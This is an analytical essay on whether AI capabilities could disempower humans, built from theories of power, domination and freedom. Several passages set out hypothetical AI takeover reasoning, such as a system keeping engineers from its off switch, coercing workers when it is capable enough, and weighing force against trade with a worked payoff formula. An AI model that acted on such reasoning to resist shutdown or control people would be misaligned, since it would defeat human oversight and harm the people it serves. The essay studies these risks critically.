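# Whether AI systems' general power to act could disempower humans

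## Power to act, power over people, and three kinds of disempowerment

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means the loss of people's ability to run their own lives or to influence the decisions that shape their societies. Much of the discussion concerns takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people. Some writers also ask whether people could lose choices and influence without a takeover, as AI systems do more and more of what people used to do. Both discussions depend on the word "power", which has at least two meanings. Someone can consistently accept that AI systems are gaining power in one sense and deny that anyone is losing it in the other.

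### Ability and control

In its broadest sense, power is ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the word shares its root with the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". For Pitkin, power is whatever makes somebody capable of doing something. Philosophers call this "power-to", or, in plainer words, power to act. It is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions and reach a broad range of goals. The theorists Peter Morriss and Steven Lukes add that power is a disposition, which can exist for years without being used. A surgeon on holiday still has the power to remove an appendix. An AI system's power to act likewise includes what it could do on request, even if nobody ever asks.

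Power over people is a relation between two parties. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined it roughly as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even if they all comply, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A police officer who turns traffic off its normal route does have power over the drivers.

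Dahl made this into a measure. Take the probability that B does a certain thing, x, when A takes some step, w, and subtract the probability that B does it when A does not take that step:

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

A student has, say, a 1 in 100 chance of reading a particular book over the holidays. If the teacher threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in 100. The teacher's power over him in this matter, M, is the difference between the two chances, 0.98. If the threat didn't change the chance, M would be zero.

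Dahl's formula applies to any A whose actions can change what B does, although he had only people and human groups in mind. It does not depend on A's intent. In Dahl's example, a son reliably goes swimming when his father asks him to mow the lawn, so M is negative even though the father did not want this result. Under this formula, a system could therefore have power over people without intending to influence them.

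Dahl also separates power from its base, the resources someone can draw on, such as a president's veto or patronage. The base is inert until someone uses it to change another's behaviour. Money, machines and skill are bases, and a party may have plenty of them without influencing anyone. He found no way to add up power over different people in different matters. He could bring ten students to a Friday examination, and the New Haven police could keep about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit, but he thought the question of who had more power had no answer. Likewise, anyone who claims that AI systems are gaining power over people should specify which people and which of their actions.

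Philosophers disagree about how power to act and power over people are related. Lukes, in his later work, and the feminist philosopher Amy Allen treat power over people as one kind of power to act, the ability to impose one's will on others. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the two concepts are too different to combine. The disagreement matters little for AI, because even if all power over people is a kind of power to act, much power to act isn't power over people. For example, a mechanic might be able to repair any engine without having power over anyone.

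Power over people need not disempower them, either. The standard example is an honourable basketball coach, from *Rethinking Power* (Allen, 1998), an essay against treating power only as domination or only as empowerment. The coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, so the players do things they would not otherwise have done. But they have consented, and the coach uses the position to improve their skills, unite them and advance their careers and wellbeing. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) concludes that it would be a mistake to say the coach disempowers the team. If the coach could end any player's career on a whim, and no player could object or leave, the players would be disempowered even if the training stayed the same, because the coach would not be accountable to them.

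Discussions of AI takeover usually start from power to act, though they do not always say so. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a leading version of the argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith defines power, roughly, as whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives", such as money, computing power and energy. As Bales observes, this is power to act. It does not have to involve anyone else, so a settler alone on an island would gain power by building a better plough. But Carlsmith's conclusion is about humans losing power to systems they no longer control, so the argument has to show how AI systems' power to act would lead to that loss.

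### Three things people can lose

Bales distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment. The first, *domination*, is being subject to another's illegitimate power over you. Bales leaves largely open what makes power illegitimate, but one plausible sign is that its holder can use it against your interests or without regard to them. An employer who keeps a migrant maid's passport dominates her, even while he asks nothing unreasonable of her. An AI system would similarly dominate people if it ran a region's payments and could freeze the account of anyone who disobeyed it, and no person or court could overrule it. The philosopher Philip Pettit counts the mere ability to interfere as domination, but Bales concentrates on cases where the stronger party uses that ability, since those are harder to predict.

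*Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a good day-to-day life, which includes getting food and shelter, keeping up friendships, and doing things that seem worth doing. A flood that destroys a family's house and scatters their neighbours incapacitates the family, at least for a time. AI systems could incapacitate many people by using so much land or energy that too little is left to live on.

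*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. On a much smaller scale, the same thing happens to a village when a distant ministry takes over its affairs. The villagers still farm but have no say over the road, the school or the law. If AI disenfranchised humanity, AI systems would decide what to build, what to research and whether to fight, and human opinion would make no difference to the outcome.

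Bales's term "disenfranchisement" applies to humanity as a whole, so humanity would not count as disenfranchised if one dictator used AI systems to rule everybody else. Nearly all people would lose their say in how they are governed, but a human would still be in charge. The right word for the dictator's rule over the others is domination. In another borderline case, AI systems might leave votes and public offices alone and instead shape what people want and believe. Bales does not call this disenfranchisement, but thinks much of the same reasoning applies to it.

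Each of these losses can occur without the others. In one of Bales's cases, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and goes on living well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Nobody need go hungry or take orders, but people have no say in most of what happens from then on, so they are disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Some would deny that this is disempowerment at all, since people can still build a flourishing society of their own. Bales leaves the point partly open, arguing that whether the word fits depends partly on whether the situation is bad.

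Incapacitation without domination is more ordinary. When a company upstream diverts a river, the farmer downstream may lose his farm even though the company has never given him an order and may not know he exists. A rich courtier whose king can ruin him tomorrow is dominated but not incapacitated, since he has his house, friends and comforts for as long as the king allows it. The family that lost its home in the flood may still live in a working democracy and vote in the next election.

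Losing power in any of these senses is not necessarily bad. Few people would object if a cruel dictator lost control of a country, for example. Carlsmith worries about disempowerment that runaway AI systems impose on humans, but does not assume that humans should always keep power.

### Less than before, or a smaller share

People can end up with less power than they had, or they can keep or increase what they have while their share of influence shrinks, which is called relative disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for both the economy and culture. Suppose that people control 90 units of an economy of 100 and, some decades later, 180 units of an economy of 1,800. They have twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from nine tenths to one tenth, and most of what the economy produces now meets somebody else's demand.

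Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous peoples in North America as their example for culture. Modern tools and digital media have helped many Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach more people, and have strengthened ties between tribes. In some ways these cultures are more vibrant than ever, but they are marginal within the states that surround them.

In absolute disempowerment, people can do less than before. The extreme form is incapacitation, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich on paper, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Extreme relative disempowerment amounts to disenfranchisement.

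If living standards hold up, Kulveit and colleagues judge a shrinking human share more harshly in the economy than in culture. In the economy, they call it an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. In culture, they find it "not obviously bad in and of itself", though it would leave people less able to steer where culture goes. The difference is easier to understand by considering what the share is used for. A tenth of a vastly larger supply of medicine or music may be more than enough, but increasing the total number of votes doesn't help a group that holds only a tenth of them to win.

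### Seizure and gradual loss

The same losses can come about in different ways. One is a seizure of power, in which some party sets out to take control and succeeds, as in a military coup. Carlsmith's scenario is of this type. An AI system that sought power would work, perhaps with great skill, to defeat the people who wanted to stop it, unlike the contamination from a nuclear meltdown, which does terrible damage but does not actively resist clean-up.

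In gradual disempowerment, human influence shrinks step by step without any such attempt, as AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and the state. Similarly, the heirs to a family firm might pass one decision after another to hired managers, each time for a good reason, until they own a company they could not run and barely understand.

Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how systems that do not seek power could cause a catastrophe on the largest scale, because people would notice the harm and the systems would not resist correction. Kulveit and colleagues think people might well notice the harm and still fail to correct it, because the companies that gain from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them. The two sides disagree about whether people could fail to correct AI systems that do not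 resist, and the definitions do not settle this.

### The missing step

By late 2026 AI systems' power to act was broad, if uneven. In November the evaluation nonprofit METR found that leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, a length that doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular tasks of their own research institute, from graphic design to planning research projects, and the two best models scored 65% on average (*We tried to automate Epoch*). In a further test, none of six models met the institute's standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

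These capabilities alone do not show that AI systems will disempower people. Power is useful for almost any goal, but the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this does not show that a capable system will pursue it, let alone pursue so much of it, and with so little regard for the consequences, that humanity ends up disempowered. Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it. The money would help with many goals, but other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

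Bales lists ten claims that bear on the case for radical disempowerment through takeover. They include the claims that some AI systems will have long-term, large-scale goals, that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to such systems, and that force will serve the systems better than peaceful cooperation. Not all ten have to be true, and Bales regards the existing arguments for the strongest of them as speculative. Several of the claims concern the systems' goals, but the company that diverted the river had no wish to harm the farmer, and the managers of the family firm never plotted against the heirs, so disempowerment does not require hostile goals. We therefore need to ask what else must be true, besides AI systems being able to do a great deal, before it follows that humans can do or decide less.

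## Whether one party's gain in power is another's loss

The simplest argument that capable AI systems will disempower people has two premises. One is that whenever one party gains power, another loses it. The other is that AI systems will gain a great deal of power. It seems to follow that others will lose power, presumably including people.

Bales presents this argument but rejects it because the meaning of "power" changes partway through. The claim about dual nature is true of domination. If an employer comes to dominate a maid, his gain consists partly in her loss. But the usual case for expecting AI systems to gain power is about power to act, which has no dual nature. Bales gives the example of a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer. The researcher grows rich and can do much more than before, patients who would have died can also do more, and nobody else has to become less capable.

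If "power" means domination throughout the argument, we need separate evidence that AI systems will dominate anyone. If it means power to act, not every gain is another party's loss, as the example of the cure shows.

Bales avoids the more familiar phrase "zero-sum" because the argument doesn't need gains and losses to add up to exactly zero. They do in a game of poker among friends, because the winners gain the same thing the losers lose, measured in the same unit. But the employer who dominates a maid gains control of her labour, while she loses the freedom to leave, and no obvious unit measures both.

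Still, the argument would work if power to act were zero-sum after all. Some philosophers have defended views close to this.

### Hobbes and relative power

In *The Elements of Law* (1640), Thomas Hobbes wrote that one man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's, so power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and equal powers, when opposed, destroy each other. In a tug-of-war between equally strong teams, for example, the rope stays where it is. If one team then grows stronger, the other loses ground, even though its members are as strong as before. If all power were like this, people could become much more capable and still lose power to AI systems that improved faster.

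Eleven years later, in *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined a man's power without reference to other people, as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". He still implied some comparison with others when he called natural power the "eminence" of a person's faculties, such as extraordinary strength. But as the political scientist James Read points out in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (2011), the general definition doesn't require anyone to lose when someone else obtains a good. Hobbes counted riches as power, for example, and someone who uses them to buy bread from a willing baker does the baker no harm.

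Scholars explain the difference in more than one way. Read thinks Hobbes chose a neutral definition so that readers would be shocked by what happens when people pursue good things amid scarcity, with little trust or enforceable law. Field (2014) argues that Hobbes's concept of political power changed between his early and late works. On either reading, *Leviathan* derives conflict from people's circumstances. Hobbes wrote that two men become enemies if they want the same thing, "which nevertheless they cannot both enjoy".

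One party's gain in power is often another's loss. Read rejects the zero-sum view but acknowledges cases that support it. Some people want glory, which requires somebody else's defeat, and in a war, whatever helps one side harms the other. The international relations scholar Robert Gilpin generalises from such cases, arguing that one state's gain in power is always another's loss, even when both are getting richer. Suppose two hostile countries have 100 tanks each, and one builds 900 more while the other builds 100 more. The second country has twice as many tanks as before but is much less safe.

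The tanks matter because the countries might fight. As Read notes, Gilpin's conclusion about power in general follows only if a state's power, even in peacetime, is just its chance of winning a future war. Two countries negotiating over fishing quotas or exchange rates may find their tanks useless. Read also warns against inferring from one party's weakness that a stronger party is keeping it weak. The political theorist Keith Dowding calls this inference the "blame fallacy", because a group can be powerless without anyone making it so.

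### Steiner's law of conservation

In *An Essay on Rights*, the philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that someone is unfree to do a thing only if another person's action makes it impossible. On this basis he proposes a Law of Conservation of Liberty, under which a society can redistribute liberty among its members but can never change the total.

Steiner argues that being able to fetch a can of beer from the refrigerator does not make people today freer on the whole than the citizens of classical Athens, who could not. There are now also many cans that people are not free to fetch, such as those in a neighbour's refrigerator. Each can that a householder buys adds something that she is free to take and her neighbour is not. If power to act worked in the same way, whatever an AI system became able to do with a machine or a piece of land would be matched by something that others could no longer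 do with it.

Steiner relies on the fact that two people often cannot both do the same thing. He writes that Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990, but they cannot both have been free to win. The philosopher David Schmidtz, in *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), replies that each player was free to concede the match, although they could not both have conceded it. Similarly, a passenger may be free to take a certain seat on a bus because nobody else is going to take it. Two people can therefore have the same ability at the same time even if only one of them could use it.

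Andreas Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, rejects the law outright. If a man breaks somebody's legs, the victim can no longer walk around, and it is hard to see who has gained an equal freedom. Better sanitation makes people healthier and so able to do more, without making others less able. The sanitation example assumes that freedom is ability, which Steiner would not accept, since an illness that nobody caused does not make anyone unfree in his sense. But ability is what matters here, because power to act is an ability.

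Another of Schmidt's examples, which comes from the philosopher Ian Carter, works even on Steiner's own terms. Two people are in a room with ten places to stand. If they divide the room into halves, each can stand in five places. If they share the whole room, each can stand in nine, which is everywhere except where the other is. Sharing therefore raises the total from ten to eighteen, so the amount of freedom depends on the rules for using things as well as on how many things there are.

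In *Explaining the First Thing about Libertarianism*, the libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester objects instead that the zero-sum view would leave the word "liberty" without content. On that view, a man who runs away from a murderer restricts the murderer's liberty, and every possible set of rules allows exactly as much liberty as it takes away. Nobody could then object to a law on the ground that it made people less free overall. These consequences would make Steiner's law inconvenient for libertarians, but they do not show that it is false.

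Power may not have a total that could stay constant. When the United States abolished slavery, slaves gained control over their own labour and slave-owners lost the freedom to force them to work. Abolition was plainly right, but as *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* points out, we have no unit in which to subtract the owners' loss from the slaves' gain. Will Kymlicka's comparison of London with communist Albania raises the same difficulty. If we only counted how often people were prevented from doing something, London might seem less free than Albania, which denied people the vote and freedom of religion but had few traffic lights. Dahl had similar trouble adding up power over different people. Formal measures of an agent's options avoid some of this difficulty by fixing in advance what to count, but if ordinary freedoms cannot be added up, nobody can establish that their total is constant.

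### Power that people produce together

If power is not zero-sum, we still need to know how it grows and who gets it. The sociologist Talcott Parsons gave the most developed answer in the 1950s and 1960s. He was replying to C. Wright Mills, who had argued that a small elite was concentrating power in its own hands in the United States. Parsons thought Mills had considered only how a society divides power, and had forgotten that a society must first produce power, as it does wealth.

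Parsons compared government to banking. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, and the bank lends the money to firms, whose investments can make the economy grow. Citizens similarly trust a government and commit to obeying its laws, which allows the government to do things for them that they could not have done separately. Parsons's example is the New Deal, which expanded the American government's role in the economy during the 1930s. The process can also reverse, as in a bank run. Parsons thought the anti-communist accusations of the McCarthy era had destroyed so much trust that they reduced the total amount of power. His theory treats zero-sum politics as a special case. When leaders only carry on old routines, nobody creates new power, so one group can gain only what another loses.

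The philosopher Hannah Arendt went further than Parsons in separating power from conflict. In her view, power belongs only to groups, and it exists only while people act together. A crowd that fills a square to demand an election has a power that none of its members has alone, and each person who joins adds to that power without taking any from the others.

Read finds both theories useful but unsatisfactory. Arendt calls power and violence opposites, yet many of her own examples combine them. She credits the Vietnamese guerrillas' success against the American military to their organisation, although the guerrillas also used a great deal of violence. Read thinks zero-sum theorists make the opposite mistake. They admit that people in politics cooperate as well as compete, but call only the competition power, whereas Arendt reserves the word for cooperation. In real politics, cooperation and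 competition are hard to separate. Rival parties, for example, have to cooperate to maintain the rules under which they compete.

Read's criticism of Parsons matters more for AI. Read argues that Parsons explains how a whole society's power can grow, but not what this growth does for the people in it. He compares Parsons to an economist who can track a country's total output but not a typical household's income. The historical sociologist Michael Mann has used Parsons's ideas to explain the rise of the first states, in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere, around 3000 BC. These states could do far more than the societies before them, but in Mann's account most of their subjects lost out because they could no longer leave. A civilisation with very capable AI systems might likewise be able to do more than any earlier one while most of its people could do less.

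Read does not offer a finished theory, and says that nobody else has an adequate one. He asks that a better theory allow for gains everyone shares, losses everyone shares, and gains at another's expense, without assuming in advance that any of these is normal. He also wants it to trace changes in total power down to households and individuals.

### Shared, rival and contested outcomes

Whether one party's gain in power is another's loss depends partly on what people want to use their power for. Some outcomes, such as a cure for a disease, can benefit everyone at once. Others involve rival goods, such as a plot of land, where what one party takes is unavailable to the rest. In a contested decision, such as an election, one side gets its way only if the other does not.

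Suppose people and AI systems each start with 10 units of capacity. The AI systems' capacity then grows tenfold, to 100, while people's doubles, to 20. People's share of the total falls from a half to a sixth.

Suppose a cure takes 60 units of research to find, and people and AI systems can pool their efforts. At the start they have 20 units between them, which is too few. After the change they have 120 and can find the cure. If the AI systems' capacity had only doubled, as people's did, the total would have been 40 and there would be no cure. The AI systems' faster growth therefore helped the patients, even though it reduced people's share of the total. A cure works just as well for one patient when others use it too, so the gain brings no offsetting loss. Patients might still miss out, for instance if whoever controls the cure keeps it secret or charges more than they can pay. They would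 then be no sicker than before, but whoever controls the cure would have new power over them.

Land works differently. Suppose that 100 hectares are for sale, that capacity takes the form of money, and that both sides spend all their money on land. If people have h units and AI systems have a units, then

people's land = 100 × h / (h + a)

At the start, people can buy 50 hectares. After the change they can buy only about 17, because their money has doubled but the price per hectare has risen sixfold. When a total is fixed and both sides want as much of it as possible, the side that grows more slowly ends up with less than it had.

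The loss depends on what the AI systems, or the people who run them, spend their money on. If they still spent only 10 units on land, people would get about 67 hectares, more than before. If they bought none, people could have all 100. The supply can also grow. Bales gives the example of a new mining technology, which could leave both its inventor and others with more of a resource. If better farming tripled the yield of each hectare, 17 hectares would feed as many people as 50 once did.

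The bus passenger example suggests that people lose nothing if AI systems could outbid them for land but don't, since a passenger can take a seat as long as nobody else is going to. But the passenger can't count on the seat, because someone else could take it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a similar case, which Schmidt discusses at length, in which ten people are in a locked room with a single key and a door that will let one person out and then close for good. Any one of them can leave while the others stay put, but the first to go traps the other nine. People who can buy land only because AI systems aren't bidding for it are in a similar position. They can do as much as before, but they may not be able to rely on still being able to do it later.

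In a contested decision, by contrast, people lose something at once. Suppose a region has to decide whether to flood a valley for a reservoir, and the side with more capacity gets its way. If people and AI systems have 10 units each, neither side can count on winning. If people have 20 and the AI systems have 100, people will lose every time the AI systems take the other side. Even if people's capacity had grown ninefold, to 90, they would still lose, because the AI systems would still have more. Hobbes's account of power as the excess of one power above another is right in this kind of case.

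People can lose power to AI systems that never oppose them. Having power over a contested decision means being able to get one's way if others object. People who lost this ability would no longer be the ones deciding, even if they kept getting the decisions they wanted for years because the AI systems happened to agree with them.

Greater capacity often does not give a party more weight in a decision, contrary to the assumption so far. In an election, each adult has one vote and an AI system has none, however capable either becomes. The AI system's gain in capacity would affect the result only indirectly, for example if it persuaded voters or drew up the options they choose from.

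Elections also show that a contest can leave both sides with more power than they would have without it. The political theorist Mark Haugaard, whose work Read discusses, argues that the losers of an election accept defeat because the rules preserve their chance of winning the next one. In a violent struggle, the losers might stay subordinate for good. Haugaard therefore considers democratic power positive-sum for the system as a whole. Read adds that this holds only if the losers have a real prospect of winning later. If capacity decided the result, a side with 20 units against 100 would have no such prospect and much less reason to accept the rules.

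A gain in power to act is therefore by itself a loss to others only in contested decisions, and only if that power counts as weight in the decision. With rival goods, others lose only if the party that gained power also takes some of what they want, and finding a cure need not make anyone worse off. So the dual-nature argument can work if it is about weight in decisions instead of power in general. But it then needs evidence that AI systems' growing ability to do things will give them, or whoever controls them, that weight.

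## From power to act to domination of people

Controlling the people who would otherwise make a decision is one way to gain influence over it. A system with broad abilities might do this deliberately, by making people work for it or stopping them from getting in its way. On some accounts of freedom, people are already unfree if a system could control them whenever it chose, even if it does nothing.

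If AI systems would have to use such power to dominate people, we need to know what they would gain from using it before we can expect them to do so. If merely having the power is enough for domination, we only need to know that they have it and that nobody can restrain them.

### Why a capable system might control people

Bales gives two reasons why a system that seeks power to act might also seek power over people. One is that people's labour is useful. A system that ran a port could move more cargo if it could make the dockers work whenever ships came in. The other is that people are a threat, since they might shut the system down or build a competitor. The port system might therefore keep engineers away from its off switch even if it had no work for them.

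Neither reason implies that the system would make people miserable. It could grow rich and pay for labour, and it could protect itself by keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments do with explosives. How much people lost would depend partly on the system's goal. A port system that aimed to clear today's ships would need a day's work from the dockers. A broadly-scoped goal covers long times and large scales, so more resources always help to achieve it. If the system aimed to move as much cargo as possible for ever, another hour of work would always help, and even a short strike would be worth preventing. The dockers might lose the time and freedom to build decent lives, and control of the government would help the system too. Domination could then lead to incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop broadly-scoped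 goals.

It is also unclear when hiring people would count as dominating them. Amy Allen, who described the honourable basketball coach, discusses a view on which power over someone is domination unless its holder uses it for that person's benefit. On another view, it is domination only if it works to the person's disadvantage. If the port system paid the dockers well, but only because it needed the cargo moved, it would dominate them on the first view and not on the second. Bales favours the first view. That seems too broad, since few employers hire people for the employees' benefit, so most would dominate anyone they had power over. A system that uses force and leaves people worse off much more clearly dominates them.

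### The Goldilocks zone

A system has both the means and a reason to control people only if its abilities fall within a certain range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Suppose a system runs a country's electricity grid. If it is weak, engineers who dislike its orders can disconnect it. If it is stronger, it may be able to prevent this and to cut off power to the home of any engineer who refuses to work. It still needs engineers to repair the lines, and is still vulnerable to sabotage. If it later acquires robots that repair lines better than any engineer, and defences that no saboteur can breach, it will gain nothing by controlling engineers.

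If AI systems improve gradually, some system will probably pass through this range. Bales also considers that the range might not exist, because any system able to overpower people would already be too capable to need their labour or fear their resistance. This is less likely if a system's abilities are uneven. The grid system might be far better than people at planning and breaking into computers, but have no way to climb a pylon. AI systems' abilities are uneven now, so a system could plausibly become able to coerce people before it could do without them.

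With many systems, the outcome is harder to predict. A system in the zone might rely on other AI systems for labour instead of people, or more capable systems might decide what happens to people. Control of people might also be temporary. Once the grid system had its robots, it might leave the engineers alone, especially if its goal was modest. But a system that gets nothing from people has one less reason to avoid harming them, and it could still take land and energy they need without controlling anyone.

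### Force and trade

An AI system that needed people's labour might do better to pay for it, even if it could overpower them. Bales compares this to relations between countries. A country that wants its neighbour's timber will often find it cheaper to buy it than to invade, because war is expensive even for the winner and the invader might lose. Trade can also make the neighbour less dangerous, because both countries would lose business if they fought.

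Suppose the engineers' work is worth 100 units to the grid system. If it pays them 40, it gains 60. Forcing them to work costs only 10, for a gain of 90, but there is some probability, p, that the engineers will fight back and shut the system down, at a cost to it of 200. The expected gain from force is then

(1 − p) × 90 − p × 200

If p, the engineers' chance of success, is 30%, force gains the system only 3 units on average, so it should pay. If p is 5%, force gains it about 76 units, more than it would get by paying. With these invented numbers, force is the better choice only if p is below about 10%.

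Bales gives two reasons why people's chances might be good. They could retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, which might narrow the gap even if those systems were less sophisticated. And if several powerful systems were competing, people could ally with some against others.

Having several AI systems might also make peace less secure. Bales reports that Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many countries can make it more likely, because each country depends less on any one partner. Likewise, an AI system that could trade with other AI systems would lose less by fighting people.

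The Goldilocks zone makes force less attractive in one respect. If a system has reason to control people because they could shut it down, attacking them is risky. Force is safest against people who pose no threat, but then the only reason to control them is their labour. Bales leaves open whether abilities in the zone would favour trade, because one group can need another's labour and still get it most effectively by force, as slave-owners did for centuries.

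Peaceful dealings can also give one side power over the other. Critics have accused the US-backed Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative of using economic ties to control other countries. The grid system might lend a town money and later dictate how the town votes on energy policy. But anyone who predicts this has to explain why economic relations with AI systems would give those systems control over people, which is harder than explaining why an invader dominates the people it conquers.

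This route to domination is therefore possible but far from established. Nobody has shown that capable AI systems would do better by force than by trade, and countries have often used both in dealing with each other.

### Power that nobody uses

If Philip Pettit is right about freedom, people can lose it without any of this happening. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) compares his account with two older ones. The differences are easiest to see if a choice is pictured as a row of doors. For Hobbes, a locked door makes someone unfree only if it is the one he wants to go through. Isaiah Berlin saw that a prisoner could then become free just by learning to like prison, so he required all the doors to be open, whichever one a person prefers. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close them at will, because even when a doorkeeper is tolerant,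 people get through only because the doorkeeper lets them.

Pettit calls this kind of freedom non-domination and traces it to the Roman republic. Someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices at will and you do not control how they do it. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it and deceiving you about it.

Interference that you control is not domination. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives the example of a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise not to return it until 24 hours after he asks for it. When she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice on terms he set. If she made him wait because she had decided for herself that he drank too much, she would dominate him, even if her motive were kind.

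Domination comes in degrees, which depend partly on how heavy a penalty someone could impose and how easily they could impose it. For Pettit, whether someone is a free person depends mostly on how secure they are in the basic liberties, such as speech, religion, movement and the choice of a job, so not every dominated choice makes them unfree. People are secure enough if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which Pettit calls the eyeball test. A system that could close a woman's bank account, stop her from travelling and cut her off from her friends would probably make her an unfree person, but one that could only change which film she watches next would not.

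The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that this account makes people unfree because of things that merely might happen. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, replies that having a power is different from possibly getting it later. A neighbour who has a key to your flat can walk in tonight, even if he never does, while a neighbour without a key has no such power, even if your landlord might give him one next year. A very capable AI system with no way into a bank's computers does not dominate the bank's customers just because the bank might install it tomorrow. Broad abilities amount to domination only if they include the ability to interfere with particular people now.

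Pettit also requires that the power belong to an agent that is aware of having it. He writes about people, companies and states, but he defines an agent as something that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. An AI system that runs a grid could fit this definition.

Whoever runs an AI system, rather than the system itself, may hold the power to dominate others. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that an AI system may be only the means of coercion, while the potential coercers are the people who decide which values to build into it. This kind of domination does not require superhuman abilities. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that digital advertising and social media algorithms already threaten people's freedom from unaccountable power.

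### Sparrow's argument against friendly AI

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's account to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every domain. Many people who fear superintelligence hope to make it friendly, so that it cares about human interests. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this would not keep people free. A superintelligent system could interfere in their choices and, as writers who worry about superintelligence generally assume, could defeat any attempt to limit its power. People could therefore act as they wished only as long as the system let them, which is domination on Pettit's account.

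In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow thinks people should avoid depending on such luck. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

The argument depends on a judgement about cases like a slave with a kindly master. Suppose the master lets the slave do as he likes all his life. If the slave is still unfree, how he is treated cannot be the reason, and the master's power seems to be the best explanation. Pettit makes the same point about a husband whose society gives him powers over his wife that he never uses. A benevolent superintelligence would be in the master's position.

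However, slavery involves so many wrongs that it is hard to tell which ones people are reacting to. Kolodny thinks the main one is inferiority, or having a lower rank than another person. He accepts that being subject to someone's power may also be objectionable, but thinks it matters less. If he is right, we can learn less about AI from the kindly master, because in his view only individual human beings can rank above or below one another. A superintelligence could have power over everyone without making anyone its inferior in his sense.

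Pettit replies that a slave's main complaint is being at the master's mercy, and that the slave's low rank follows from this. He also thinks people can be dominated without knowing it. If you learned that a stranger had been able to empty your bank account for the past year, you would probably think something had been wrong all along, even though you had never felt inferior to him. This favours Pettit's explanation.

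Sparrow compares people living under a superintelligence to pets. A dog free to roam the house can play only as long as its owner allows, and it works to keep its owner pleased. Sparrow expects that people would similarly try to please a superintelligence, and that worrying about its reaction would make it harder for them to plan. People could suffer these losses even if the superintelligence never interfered with them.

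Most people see nothing wrong with an owner's power over a dog, because a dog could not manage in a city by itself. Being a pet would be worse for people because they can run their own lives. Some might accept it anyway. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that people want to be "the family pet" and have someone look after them all the time.

A well-run guardianship, in which the people who know best govern everyone else, is a harder test. Robert Dahl objected to guardianship because no group has ever shown that it has the necessary knowledge and virtue. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligent system might have the knowledge. It would still face the philosopher David Estlund's objection that knowing more than others does not give anyone the right to rule them. A doctor who knows what a patient should eat, for example,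 has no right to control what the patient eats.

Whether a good guardian dominates people depends on whether they can remove it. Central bankers set interest rates without asking voters, but legislators can question them, replace them and change the bank's mandate. If the bankers did their job just as well but nobody could overrule or dismiss them, they would dominate the public on Pettit's account. Sparrow's argument therefore works only for AI systems that people cannot restrain. He thinks people could not restrain a superintelligence, but that does not show that every system with broad abilities would be impossible to restrain.

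### Whether benevolent power can be legitimate

If institutions can restrain a powerful system, its power may be legitimate. Under fiduciary theory, for example, those who govern must act in the interest of the governed, and their power must be revocable. A benevolent system that ran a country's hospitals and railways on these terms would hold power much as a central bank does.

Rost thinks this theory leaves more room than others for giving an AI system a limited role in government. But Rost doubts that the terms could be met if the system were far more capable than its supervisors, because they would need the practical ability to override it as well as the formal right. Rost has this doubt even while assuming that the system tries to do its job.

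Bales suggests that AI systems that respect human flourishing could set up institutions to limit what other AI systems can do to people. But if people did not control the protective systems either, they would depend on those systems' goodwill, and on Pettit's account they would still be dominated.

Designers might instead try to build the limits into the system. In his earlier work, Pettit counted interference as arbitrary if nothing forced the interferer to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judged them. Sparrow agrees that people could remain free alongside a system that could not act against their interests, but not alongside one that merely never wants to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and warns that a fixed idea of people's interests might turn out to be wrong. He also wonders whether something with such limits on its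 desires would be an agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

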